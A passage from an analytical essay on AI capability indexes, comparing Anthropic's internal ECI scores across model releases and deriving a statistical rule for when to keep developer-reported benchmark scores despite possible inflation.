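The two indexes give o1 nearly the same score, but the gain from o1 to o3 is almost 50% larger on Anthropic's. An analyst who took o1's score from one index and o3's from the other would get a gain that appears in neither index.

Outsiders cannot repair the link without the internal scores. The consulting statistician behind abstatisticalconsulting had to read values off a published plot to relate the AECI to METR's time horizons in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*.

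Anthropic treats close models cautiously too. In its July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic called that model and Claude Mythos 5 statistically indistinguishable. A refit with more benchmarks appeared in Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1:

| Model | July AECI | September AECI | September 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | 160.7 | 157.4–167.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 159.5 | 156.3–165.5 |
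| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 162.0 | 158.2–169.0 |

Adding data moved Opus 5's score by 1.4 points and Mythos 5's by 1.8, both more than the 0.8-point gap between them in July. The order stayed the same, but the July lead was too small to mean much.

Anthropic uses the index to study trends. The Mythos Preview card reports that progress in Anthropic's models had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic placed the break in the trend. Anthropic tested this result by removing groups of benchmarks and models, and by refitting the index at each past release with only the data available then. It considered the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty.

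*Over eight months of progress in two* went further, raising the possibility that Mythos Preview marked the start of a faster trend. By September, Anthropic had concluded that later models pointed to a one-time jump that shifted the trend line upwards, not a lasting change in speed. The upward bend was visible in April, but it took several more models to establish its size and meaning.

### What dropping developer scores costs

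The main loss from excluding developer-reported scores is in coverage of early models, which may have few independent scores. Under Epoch AI's four-benchmark minimum, an early model with three independent scores and six from its developer would drop out of an index that excluded the developer's scores.

Removing developer-reported scores also reduces precision. If all the scores in Zhu's dataset were equally informative, removing the 26% that came from developers would raise standard errors by about 16%. The increase would be about 29% on the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones, where developers supplied 40% of the scores. Breadth also has some value, since Lin and Lin predicted hidden results better from a wide pool of developer-reported scores than from a ten-benchmark suite.

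Keeping inflated scores can therefore give a more accurate estimate than dropping them. Suppose a model has n_i independent scores and n_d developer-reported ones, single-benchmark estimates scatter by σ, and the developer's scores are too high by g. Comparing the expected squared errors shows that keeping every score is better when:

g < σ√(1/n_i + 1/n_d)

The right-hand side is the standard error of the difference between the model's two group averages. With a scatter of 3 ECI points, the thresholds are:

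| Independent scores | Developer scores | Keep the developer scores if inflation is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 2.3 ECI points |
| 4 | 12 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 12 | 1.1 |

If the developer's scores were inflated by 2 points, it would make sense to keep them in the first row and drop them in the other two. Pooling the developer's scores with independent ones is therefore easiest to justify when few outsiders have tested a model, as with most early models, and becomes harder to justify as independent scores accumulate.

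The rule applies to one model's estimated level. The case for keeping developers' scores is stronger in a trend or ranking, where shared inflation may cancel out. Within one project, an analyst can also keep these scores for the long trend and exclude them from the comparison of current models. The analyst should then report the two sets of estimates separately, because a model's value can differ between the fits.
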